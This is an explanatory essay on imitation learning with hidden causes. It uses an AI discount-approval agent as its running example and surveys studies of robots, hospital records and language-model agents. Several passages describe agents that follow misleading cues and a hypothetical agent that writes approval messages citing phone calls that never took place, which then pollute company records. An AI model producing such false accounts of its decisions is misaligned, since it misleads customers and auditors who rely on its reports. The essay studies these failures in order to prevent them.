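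Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *BPP*. They gave real robots tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same drawer twice. Adding past camera images lowered the success rate in two of four tasks, from 11% to 0% in the drawer search and from 40% to 25% in a task with marshmallows. They attribute the drops to poor coverage: the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the demonstrations contain only a tiny share of the histories a robot may produce when acting on its own.

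In a simulated task where the robot types a password, the model was also trained to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is exactly what it needed to remember. It got better at this on new demonstrations by the expert, but on its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The model had learned to infer the count from signs that appeared only in expert behaviour, so training it to track the right quantity did not help.

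The remedy uses a separate vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, and shows the robot only those. This raised the average success rate from 13% with the full history to 54%. In one task, the model with the full history caught up after enough extra demonstrations. The argument about the exception code still holds, because extra demonstrations by several people with different habits can break a misleading pattern, while extra discount records all contain the same one.

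### Recording what the expert pays attention to

Another approach collects evidence of the expert's reasons during the demonstration. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. Training then penalised the model for predicting the wrong action and for concentrating on parts of the image that the person had not looked at. The model needs no eye tracker after training.

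The gaze method raised scores by an average of 27% over ordinary behavioural cloning when the screen displayed the previous action as a misleading number. The gain was 13% on the normal games and about 8% in the driving simulator, on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. The larger gain with the misleading number suggests that gaze helps against causal confusion. The method assumes that irrelevant things don't affect where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that this isn't always true, since people get distracted, and that they did not design the method for the copycat problem.

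Dai and colleagues ask people more directly which objects matter. While teaching a robot arm, a person attaches small markers to those objects and describes the task aloud, for example "pick up the cup". Software finds the objects in the camera images and blanks out the rest, and the robot learns from what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

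In one simulated test, the robot had to pick up a red block. In the demonstrations, the block was on the left or right of a table, never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained this way almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while every rival method succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this advantage may have come from extra training images with labelled object positions but no demonstrations of the task.

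In an office version of this method, the manager could highlight the fields she used. She would highlight the phone call and not the code, which she hadn't yet typed when she decided. This works only if she knows what influenced her and is willing to say so. A manager who approved a discount as a favour might highlight something else.

### Large robot policies and language-model agents

Most of these experiments used small models trained for one task. The same fault appears in recent robots, which use larger models whose broad knowledge of the world might be expected to help them find the right cause. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, often succeed in familiar settings by following irrelevant visual cues, according to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026). *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites several studies in which such models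 carried out a familiar task even when the instruction was missing or had changed.

The instruction is among the inputs, so this is causal confusion in the strict sense. *CofactVLA* (2026) reduces it by also computing the model's response with the instruction hidden and suppressing what comes from the image alone. On real robots in unfamiliar conditions, the success rate rose by 52.3 percentage points.

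Sometimes changing the training data is enough. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with one background colour. One method identified horizontal pulls in front of a white background as the demonstrations causing failures and rebalanced the data, after which the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Another method wrongly attributed the failures to the book on top. Rebalancing works only if some demonstrations break the pattern, and the discount records contain no approval without a code.

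Language-model agents can learn misleading cues too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a small model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems. They added an irrelevant label, resembling a web index entry, to every factual question. When they later put the label on simple maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy was nearly the same either way (83.0% and 84.4%), so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the fault.

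With a different cue, the effect persisted when at least 80% of the training questions that contained the cue were factual, and disappeared at 70%. It appeared for web search, which the model had learned to use well, but not for the programming tool, with which it made little progress. A better agent may therefore be more prone to this fault, although Yang and colleagues trained only one small model, once per condition. The model also learned from rewards for correct answers rather than by copying people. Yang and colleagues removed the effect by having another language model penalise unnecessary searches, which was possible because it could tell from the question whether a search was needed.

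An agent that looks up past cases can pick up the same kind of error without any training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from simulated household tasks. When the task is to heat something, the microwave appears in the agent's stored notes and going to it is the right action. The agent may then go to the microwave whenever one appears in a note, whatever the current task is. In one test on these tasks, adding a memory of past cases raised a model's accuracy from 52% to 76%, but also raised the rate at which it followed such misleading patterns from 11% to 40%.

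### What the remedies cannot supply

The remedies need different things, such as an expert who will answer questions, a safe place for trial runs, or a record of where people looked. But they all get the learner to use some of its inputs and ignore others, so they work only if the cause is among those inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to a car horn while the learner has only a camera. Recording where the driver looked wouldn't capture the horn.

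To limit the damage, *The Trap of Trajectory* proposes removing whatever is common to all notes written in the same context. With one memory system, this cut the rate at which the agent followed misleading patterns from 58% to 38%, even when the patterns' common cause was unrecorded. The method makes the agent less likely to rely on a proxy, but it doesn't identify the true cause.

If the company deletes the phone call field from its discount form, three inputs and eight candidate diagrams remain, and none of the diagrams is right. The manager's answers to queries will look inconsistent, because she will approve one request and refuse another that is identical on the form. Live requests will still show that the exception code is useless. The search will then return customer size as the cause, because it is the best remaining candidate and gives the right answer on 160 of 200 requests.

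## When the cause of the decision is missing from the data

Without the phone call field, every rule the agent can build from the discount form will disagree with the manager on some requests, so new evidence can't identify a correct rule, although it can in causal confusion. If we assume that the size of the requested discount is unrelated to the call, the customer's size is the agent's only useful input.

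### How often the agent is wrong

A model trained on the 200 records could always make the more likely decision, approving every large customer's request and refusing every small customer's. As before, it would be right on 160 of the 200 requests. It would wrongly approve discounts for 20 large customers with no confirmed harm and refuse them for 20 small customers whom the outage hurt.

The agent could also choose at random, using the recorded chances of approval (80% for large customers and 20% for small ones), much as a language model often picks its next word. On average it would approve 80 large customers and 20 small ones, as the manager did, but not the same customers. Of the large customers, 80% had a call, and the agent approves 80% of these. The other 20% had no call, and it refuses 20% of these. The share it gets right is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The share is the same for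 small customers, so the agent is right on only 136 of the 200 requests on average. A company would not find these errors by comparing the agent's approval rates with the manager's, because the rates match on average.

More generally, suppose a share q of a group had a call, and the agent approves a share p of the group without knowing who had one. It is right on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For large customers q is 0.8, so this share is 0.2 + 0.6p, which can't exceed 0.8. Another 10,000 records of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of q but wouldn't show which large customers had no call. A more capable model might guess that such calls take place, but it still couldn't tell which customers had one.

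When q is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever p is. In a region where account managers phone about half of the large customers and half of the small ones, neither rule does better than a coin toss.

| Rule | Right on 200 requests, old pattern of calls | Right on 200 requests, calls equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all large, refuse all small | 160 | 100 |
| Approve 80% of large and 20% of small at random | 136 on average | 100 on average |
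| Approve if a call took place | 200 | 200 |

("Right" here only means that the agent decided as the manager did. Whether the calls led her to better decisions is a separate question.)

### A proxy in hospital records

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied a real proxy using the records of 669,452 patients. These were all the patients treated at two Boston hospitals during a one-year period in 2005 and 2006, except those who were over 89 or whose age or sex was unknown. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they picked one test per patient at random and looked up the patient's previous test of the same kind, if there was one. They tried to predict whether the patient was still alive three years after the end of the one-year period.

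They compared two kinds of information. One was the test result, including any flag for an abnormally high or low value. The other was the timing of the order: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. Every model also accounted for the patient's age, sex and race.

For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having had the test was significantly associated with the odds of survival, whatever the result. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive.

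Timing was often more informative than the test result. When the models used pairs of consecutive tests, either the result or the timing improved the predictions for 174 kinds of test, and timing did better in 118 of them (68%). In a separate analysis of which patients returned to hospital within 30 days, timing did better in 56 of 70.

The white blood cell count, which rises with many infections, is a good example. The table compares patients who had a normal result at an unusual time with patients who had an abnormal result at a more ordinary time.

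| Normal result | Survived | Abnormal result | Survived (low count) | Survived (high count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered at 4 am | 85.4% | Ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Ordered on a Sunday | 87.8% | Ordered on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients at 4 am, and they rarely repeat a blood test within a day unless something worries them. The timing of a test order can therefore indicate how sick a patient is, even though it doesn't make anyone sicker. Agniel and colleagues conclude that the timing reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which the record usually doesn't contain in any other form.

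The doctor's worry is an inference, since the data contain only its supposed effects. Early-morning tests are more often for patients already staying in the hospital, although this explained only part of the link between the hour and survival. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. The models were deliberately simple, and the hour and the numerical result were more closely matched when the models used one test per patient. The hour was then the best single predictor for 104 of 248 tests, and the result for 106. Still, a doctor's judgement is the most natural explanation for why patients with normal results did so badly when the test was ordered at an odd time.

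Even the amount of data about a person can be a proxy for something else, such as how ill they are. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. The severely ill had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. A researcher who kept only patients with plenty of data would therefore select sick people. Similarly, a company that trains an agent only on its best-documented accounts may be selecting the accounts that gave it trouble.

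A model that relies on the hour of a test will do well as long as doctors keep their habits. If the hospital began drawing every patient's blood at 4 am, or an agent took over the ordering and ran tests on its own schedule, the hour would no longer reflect a doctor's worry. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a useful precaution, measuring separately how much the pattern of testing contributes to a model's predictions. The hospital then knows how much of the model's accuracy depends on its doctors' habits.

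### When an agent can still match the expert's results

An agent that has no record of the cause of a decision will sometimes decide differently from the expert, but its results may be just as good. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when this is possible, and they call the property imitability.

Their starting point is a causal diagram with an action X, an outcome Y that measures success, and other variables, only some of which the learner can see. The learner doesn't see Y either. It needs a policy π that chooses X from the inputs it has. The expert's performance is imitable if the learner can compute from the records a policy for which

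P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the diagram. The left side is the distribution of outcomes when the policy makes the decision, and the right side is the distribution when the expert does. The words "in every model" make this a strict standard, because the policy has to work however strong or weak each arrow turns out to be.

Zhang and colleagues also give a test for imitability, the π-backdoor criterion:

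1. Delete every arrow that leaves X. This removes the effects of the action, so any remaining connection between X and Y must come from something that influenced the action.
2. Look for a set of inputs Z, all available to the policy, that accounts for this remaining connection. Once Z is known, X and Y must be independent in the reduced diagram.

In symbols, Z ⊆ Pa(Π) and (Y ⊥ X | Z) in G<sub>X̲</sub>. Here Pa(Π) is the set of inputs the policy may use, ⊥ means "is independent of", and G<sub>X̲</sub> is the diagram without the arrows out of X.

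According to their Theorem 2, the expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set Z exists. The policy is then π(x | z) = P(x | z), which is ordinary behavioural cloning using only the inputs in Z.

The discount desk fails this test. After the arrow from the decision to renewal is removed, the decision and renewal still share a cause, the confirmed harm. Knowing the customer's size doesn't remove this connection, because the outage may have hurt one large customer and not another.

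### The tail-light example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the failure with drone footage of highway traffic. A driver adjusts her speed in response to the speed, position and tail light of the car ahead. The drone can record the car's speed and position but not its tail light.

They reduce this to variables that are either 0 or 1. Z stands for the recorded speeds and positions, L for the tail light, X for the driver's acceleration and Y for how well she does. U is another hidden factor. Z and U are independent coin tosses. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. The rules are:

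L = Z ⊕ U, X = Z ⊕ ¬L, Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

This gives four equally likely cases:

| Z | U | L | Driver's action X | Driver's score Y | Score for the opposite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The driver scores 1 every time. A learner that sees only Z and X finds that she accelerates in half of the cases, whether Z is 0 or 1. A perfect clone therefore chooses between the two actions at random, with equal probability. It reproduces the recorded pattern of situations and actions exactly, but it takes the opposite action to the driver's half the time, so its average score is 0.5.

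Using Z more cleverly would not help, because substituting the rule for L into the rule for Y gives Y = X ⊕ U, and Z carries no information about U. The discount example is milder because the customer's size carries some information about the call.

Recording the outcomes alone would not solve the problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a simpler version in which the driver always does the opposite of a hidden variable. She scores 1 whether or not she accelerates, so a learner that has her scores would conclude that any policy earns 1, but a policy of always accelerating earns 0.5. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives a commercial example. Airlines charge more and sell more tickets in the holiday season, so a learner that ignores the season may conclude that higher prices increase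 sales.

### Missing causes that do no harm

A missing cause is harmless if it affects the outcome only through the decision. Zhang and colleagues show this by removing the arrow from the tail light to the driver's performance. The light still changes what she does, but Z now satisfies the criterion, and cloning her from Z reproduces her distribution of outcomes.

Suppose the unrecorded cause is an office manager's mood. She approves discounts more readily on good days, and her mood is unrelated to which customers apply or whether they renew. If she approves 80% of large customers and 20% of small ones, an agent that approves customers at random at the same rates will often disagree with her about a particular request. But the renewal rate will be the same, because her choices within each group didn't depend on the customer either.

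A missing cause is also harmless if other inputs supply the same information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that imitates her without a microphone. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. A learner that can see all three positions can work out when the driver heard a horn, so it matches her score of 1. Without a side camera, every policy scores 0.5. Likewise, the form doesn't need to mention the phone call if an outage log and the account manager's emails together establish what the call confirmed.

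Giving the agent every available input can make its imitation worse. In another highway test, Zhang and colleagues let the learner also see a car on the left. That car brakes in response to the tail light, but the weather affects both its braking and the outcome. A learner that used only Z matched the driver's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a difference of 0.0018. For a learner that also used the left car's braking, the difference was 0.2937, because that input made the learner's action depend on the weather, which the driver's action did not.

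Zhang and colleagues found that imitation is sometimes possible even when the criterion fails. For this, the learner needs a recorded intermediate result that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. It then looks for a policy that produces each intermediate result as often as the expert does. Such a policy can match the expert's average outcome without reproducing her judgement in individual cases. In one of their numerical examples, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and so does a policy that takes the same action in every case. A company that cares about the total number of renewals might accept such a policy, but the customers hurt by the outage probably would not.

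### Several decisions in a row

Most office work involves more than one decision. Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to sequences of decisions by working backwards. They choose the inputs for the last decision and redraw the diagram with the agent making that decision. They then check the decision before it in the new diagram, and continue back to the first. Each decision must either satisfy the π-backdoor criterion in the redrawn diagram or no longer influence the outcome.

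A later decision can make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose a support worker hears on the phone that an outage hurt a customer and marks the ticket urgent. The next day, an outage report confirms the harm, and the manager grants a discount because the ticket is urgent. An agent that hears no calls can't know which tickets to mark. If it also copies the manager and bases discounts on the urgent mark, it will carry its marking mistakes into the discount decision. If it uses the outage report instead, the discounts no longer depend on the mark, and the results can be as good as the staff's, as long as the mark affects nothing else.

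Kumor and colleagues tested this on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of four diagrams. In a diagram where a later decision could make up for an earlier one, the results of a learner using their method differed from the expert's by an average of 0.04%. The average gap was 0.26% for a learner that used every available input and 0.27% for one that used only the inputs the expert had used. In the fourth diagram, the expert was not imitable, and both simpler learners had an average gap of 0.19%.

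These losses are small. An expert is not imitable if the learner fails in at least one model that fits the diagram, and Zhang and colleagues built the tail-light example so that the hidden cause determines everything. In a randomly chosen model the loss is usually small. The discount agent, which is right 80% of the time under the old pattern, falls between these two cases. The criterion therefore shows whether a company has a guarantee, but not how much it will lose without one.

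Long tasks have been difficult for these methods. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) used a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot's body is pointing, but the learner has only a compass to judge direction. A hidden wind disturbs the compass and also makes the goal harder to reach. In the demonstrations, a gust from one direction might both move the compass and make the expert turn right. A learner that uses the compass associates that reading with turning right, and it steers into walls when the wind changes. The criterion for choosing the learner's inputs excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and speeds.

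Cloning with the right inputs did worse on longer routes, reaching 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one, and only 30.8% with a humanoid robot whose successful runs took more than 1,000 steps. Tagor and colleagues therefore combined the criterion with learning methods that also use the robot's own attempts. They considered only a fixed window of recent steps when choosing inputs, which is valid if influences fade after a limited time and the diagram stays the same from step to step. The combined methods reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored hidden causes almost always failed.

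The robot could work without its compass because its other inputs were good. The discount agent has no other input to base its decisions on, so without customer size it would be right on only 100 of 200 requests, even under the old pattern of calls.

### Context the expert saw and noise the expert didn't see

The phone call influenced the manager because she knew about it. Records also contain the effects of things the expert never knew about, and an agent should not try to imitate those effects. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats these two kinds of influence separately.

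Their example is an airline whose experts set profit margins. The experts know about seasonal patterns and special events, which are missing from the data. The final price also includes operating costs, which fluctuate and which the experts don't know when they set the margin. If aₜ is the recorded price at time t, then

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ

where π_E is the experts' policy, sₜ is the recorded situation, uₜᵒ is the context that only the experts saw, and uₜᵋ is the noise from operating costs, which averages zero. The learner should try to recover the effect of uₜᵒ, for instance by inferring it from what happened earlier, and should ignore uₜᵋ. Ordinary cloning can't separate them. Costs that were high last week may still be high today, so the recent history helps to predict the noise as well as the experts' choices, and the clone learns both.

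The remedy for noise is to find information that is unrelated to it. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one time has nothing to do with the noise k or more steps earlier. The history up to that earlier point, written hₜ₋ₖ, can then serve as an instrumental variable, a variable that is related to the learner's inputs but not to the noise, and that affects the action only through those inputs. The learner looks for a policy π_h that satisfies

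E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The policy's errors therefore average to zero among cases with the same older history. In practice, one model learns to generate plausible recent histories from the older history. The policy then trains on these generated histories instead of the real ones, which contain traces of the current noise.

In a simulation of the airline, Shao and colleagues trained each method on 40 runs of 500 steps. Ordinary cloning did about as badly as a random policy, and giving it the history made little difference. A method that dealt only with the noise did better, and their own method, which also inferred the hidden season from the history, did best. Inferring the season gave almost no advantage when the noise lasted 20 steps, because the learner then had to rely on information that was too old.

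Office decisions contain this kind of noise too. If staff sometimes click "approve" by mistake, an agent that looks for a hidden reason behind every odd approval will find reasons for approvals that were accidents. But Shao and colleagues' method assumes that the noise is added to the action, which suits a price better than a yes-or-no decision. The user also has to know k or an upper limit for it, which the data generally can't confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that it does not suit every setting, particularly health care, where hidden factors typically act in more complicated ways.

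### Nobody has a causal diagram of an office

The main objection to these theorems is that they start from a causal diagram, and no company has one for its discount desk. Kumor and colleagues list this as a limitation, but reply that any agent working with hidden variables needs this kind of knowledge in some form, because observations alone don't provide it.

Suppose, for example, that two companies have the same 200 discount records, but the unrecorded cause was her mood at the first company and a call about an outage at the second. Approving customers at random at the recorded rates would leave renewals unchanged at the first company but could reduce them at the second. No analysis of size and decisions could tell the two companies apart. A team that trains an agent on such records without drawing a diagram is still assuming that its company is like the first one. Shao and colleagues cite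 a similar result by Ruan and colleagues (2024), who found that exact imitation with hidden confounders is impossible without additional assumptions.

However, a company may not need the whole diagram. If something influenced both the decision and the outcome, and no record captures any step between it and either of them, no choice of inputs can satisfy the criterion, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like. The company could settle this by briefly asking the manager whether she knew anything about these customers that wasn't in the records and would have affected whether they stayed. If she mentions the calls, the company knows that it has no guarantee.

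The opposite conclusion is much harder to justify, because it requires being sure that nothing important is missing. Through interviews at Microsoft, Aranda and Venolia found gaps in all ten bug records they traced, so it seems wiser to assume that a cause is missing until someone who did the work says otherwise.

The answer can also differ between kinds of request. Shao and colleagues mention work by Jamshidi and colleagues (2023) on whether behavior can be imitated when some influences exist only in certain circumstances. If the manager takes calls only about discounts above 20%, and nothing else is missing from the data, the company could let an agent copy her decisions on smaller discounts and leave the larger ones to her.

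## Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

An agent that doesn't know about the phone calls will get some discount decisions wrong, and it can also draw false conclusions from its own decisions. In the 200 old records, every approval followed a call. An agent that has learned this pattern and then approves a request itself may conclude that a call took place. In this error, called self-delusion, an agent treats its own past action as evidence of the hidden fact that would have justified it.

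### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains self-delusion with a small puzzle. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each is equally likely to hold the prize. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and she opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand.

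Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that gets opened, and o = 1 the discovery of the prize. The model predicts well as long as it only watches the expert. Before she moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she has opened a box, it infers that the prize is inside, because she is never wrong:

P(o = 1 | a) = Σ P(o = 1 | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

(The sum runs over the two possible positions of the prize.) Now the model takes her place. It can't tell where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. But a random choice carries no information about the prize, so the correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, and P(θ | a) becomes P(θ):

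P(o = 1 | do(a)) = Σ P(o = 1 | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

The recordings alone can't show which formula is right. If somebody had put the prize in the expert's box after the expert chose it, the recordings would look the same. But the choice would then determine where the prize was, so 1 would be the correct answer for the model's own choice too.

Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion is separate from ordinary confounding in the training data. The model in the puzzle is right about the expert and goes wrong only when it acts. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues nevertheless regard self-delusion as the problem that Zhang and colleagues had already described in imitation learning. Both problems do need a hidden cause. If the model could see θ, its two formulas would give the same answer.

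### What the agent writes after an approval

Suppose the manager replied to each account manager with "Approved, as confirmed on your call", and the company includes these replies in the training data. She wrote them after deciding, so they can't help the agent decide, but the agent can learn to write them.

For a small customer, the chance that a call took place is 0.2. An agent that copies the recorded approval rates approves one small customer in five at random. The two ways of treating that approval give very different answers:

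P(call | approved, small) = 1

P(call | do(approved), small) = 0.2

A model that treats its own approval as evidence may write "as confirmed on your call" every time. The table shows how often, on average, that statement would be true for 200 new requests if the pattern of calls stays the same.

| | Approved by the agent | Call took place | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 80 | 64 | 16 |
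| Small customers | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All customers | 100 | 68 | 32 |

About a third of the messages would mention a call that never happened.

Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains this with the equation P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), where h is the hidden fact and x is the action. Drawing an action from P(x) is equivalent to drawing a hidden fact from P(h) and then acting as if one had observed it. So approving one small customer in five at random is equivalent to imagining a call about one in five and approving those.

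Gao adds that a cloned model asks questions as often as the person did, even if it knows much less. The manager never had to ask whether an account manager had phoned, because she had taken the call herself. An agent that copies her will not ask either, and its output will not show the company that a fact is missing.

A false sentence may also affect what the agent does next. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. When they replaced part of its written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, it acted according to the replacement. The model could see the whole grid, so the experiment did not test self-delusion. But the result makes it plausible that an agent would act on its own written claim that a call confirmed the harm, for example by recording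 an outage on the customer's account.

### Approvals that become precedents

The agent's approvals may then enter the same records as the manager's. There seems to be no published case of this in a company, so what follows is based on reasoning.

The manager approved 20 requests from small customers, all after a call. The agent adds 20 approvals, of which 4 followed a call. The records now contain 40 approvals, each with a message that mentions a call, but only 24 calls took place. An agent that looks up precedents or a person who audits the file will find a consistent practice of granting discounts to small customers after a call.

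An agent that always makes the more likely decision damages the records in a different way, by exaggerating the existing pattern. If it approves 100 large customers and refuses 100 small ones, the approval rate in the combined records rises from 80% to 90% for large customers and falls from 20% to 10% for small ones. Customer size now predicts decisions better than it did when the manager made all of them, so a model trained on the combined records is likely to rely on it even more.

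Ortega and colleagues describe the extreme case for language models, in which a model generates a lot of text, the text goes into its next training set, and relearning only confirms the model's delusions. They recommend using entirely different symbols for an action and for the same action as an intervention. A company could similarly record with each decision whether a person or an agent made it. An agent's approval becomes evidence of a call again if the manager checks it against what she knows about the calls, but not if she just clicks "accept" as a matter of routine.

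### Repeating the first guess

An agent working over several steps may notice that its first guess was wrong, but self-delusion can prevent this. Ortega and colleagues describe an expert who chooses repeatedly among five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model that doesn't know which arm is best has to imitate her for 20 rounds.

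When the model conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of these, it chose the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, though it won only 5 rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three runs.

Losing didn't help because the model's choice of an arm raised the odds it gave that arm more than the loss lowered them. The expert is six times as likely to choose an arm if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1), so a model that mistakes its own choice for hers multiplies the arm's odds of being the best, relative to any other arm, by 6. A loss is three times as likely on a poor arm as on the best one (0.75 against 0.25), so it divides those odds by 3. After choosing an arm and losing, the model therefore gives that arm twice the odds it had before. If the model treats its choice as an intervention,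 only the loss changes the odds, dividing them by 3.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this under many conditions. In their version, one of five arms is correct for the whole run, and each choice brings a signal, sometimes a false one, about whether it was correct. They compared an offline learner, which learns only from the expert's demonstrations, with a learner that also trains on its own interactions. Both see every earlier choice and signal, and both use this history, hₜ, to estimate the hidden context c, which here is the correct arm. The offline learner's estimate is

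p(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) p(s₁) ∏ π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

and the other learner's is

p(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) p(s₁) ∏ T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

Here p(c) is the probability of each context before the run starts, s₁ is the first situation, and T is the probability of what the learner observes after each action. The products run over all the steps so far. The formulas differ only in π_E, the probability that the expert would have taken the action. The offline learner includes this term even though it took the action itself.

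Under some conditions, the offline learner picked an arm at random and kept choosing it. After 2,000 steps it was still right only one time in five, no better than chance. The learner that trained on its own interactions matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

The offline learner sometimes matched the expert too, and a slight change in conditions could decide whether it did. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and chooses each wrong arm 2.5% of the time. Each choice multiplies the odds on the chosen arm by 36. If the signals are 90% accurate, a "wrong" signal divides those odds by 9, so they still rise fourfold. If the signals are 99% accurate, a "wrong" signal divides the odds by 99, so they fall to about a third. Swamy and colleagues also found that the offline learner succeeded under more conditions when the expert made more mistakes. A company that trains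 an agent only on its most reliable staff could therefore make this particular problem worse.

(The copycat problem produces similar repetition, but it can occur even when the cause of the expert's action is among the learner's inputs.)

### When history reveals the hidden fact

Zhang and colleagues' results on imitability concern what a learner can guarantee with the inputs it has. Swamy and colleagues ask whether it can catch up as more information arrives. They show that a learner trained on its own interactions can match the expert's average performance in the long run, under two conditions:

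- The history must eventually distinguish the possible hidden contexts. It can't do so if the signals are right exactly half the time.
- The learner must be able to recover from early mistakes. A number H limits the total cost of recovering from any single mistake.

The average loss per step is at most ε × H, where ε is the error that remains in matching the expert's actions after a long time. This bound is zero if the error disappears. The guarantee for an offline learner is weaker because it adds up the errors from the beginning. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the early errors do keep causing the learner this much loss.

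Some office work meets these conditions. A technician may know from a phone call which setting a customer changed. An agent that didn't hear the call can try one repair after another, because the fact stays the same throughout the ticket and each failed repair rules something out. The discount desk doesn't meet them, because each request depends on its own call, the agent decides once, and the customer renews or leaves months later. The agent can't learn from earlier requests, however many there are, whether an account manager phoned about the current one.

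The same difference appeared in simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. In one task, the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Behavioural cloning did sharply worse when the learner was also given the last five steps of history. DAgger, which keeps asking the expert, did not decline sharply, and with enough training it predicted better with the history than without it.

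### Training on the agent's own attempts

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that also relies on an expert. The agent predicts what the expert would do and then acts. The expert reveals what she would have done, and training corrects the prediction. This requires an available expert who knows the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues consider it an open problem to learn the same thing from stored records. More data would not solve it, because when the agent chooses a different action from the one in the record, the record can't show what would have happened next, and a record of another case may involve a different hidden fact.

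Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert after the first round of training. They trained a small model on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct positions every time, but the correct positions of the other five changed, and only the experts knew them. The model learned that the lock is open once somebody has set the last switches, so it still predicted success when it had set them itself by guessing.

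Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own attempts, with the failures labeled. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chance that the lock was open fell from 1.386 to 0.177, but the model's success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training taught the model that it often failed, but didn't teach it the code. An agent retrained this way might stop mentioning calls that never took place, but it still wouldn't know who had phoned. The researchers did not test full-scale language models.

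### Made-up facts in language models

Douglas and colleagues also describe how self-delusion could affect a chatbot. When asked who wrote a research paper, the chatbot guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model continues, and the model may then write as though Maxwell were known to be the author.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk reported by The Decoder that training on people's answers teaches models to guess like this. In his example, a model that has never come across the name of the Han Solo spin-off film is trained to give it, and so learns to answer questions whose answers it doesn't know. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) develops the argument by arguing that a model learns to use its knowledge when it knows the answer, but when it doesn't, it may either memorise that one answer or generalise and learn to make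 things up. The people who write the answers can't avoid this because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg and Schulman both favour reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model produces itself.

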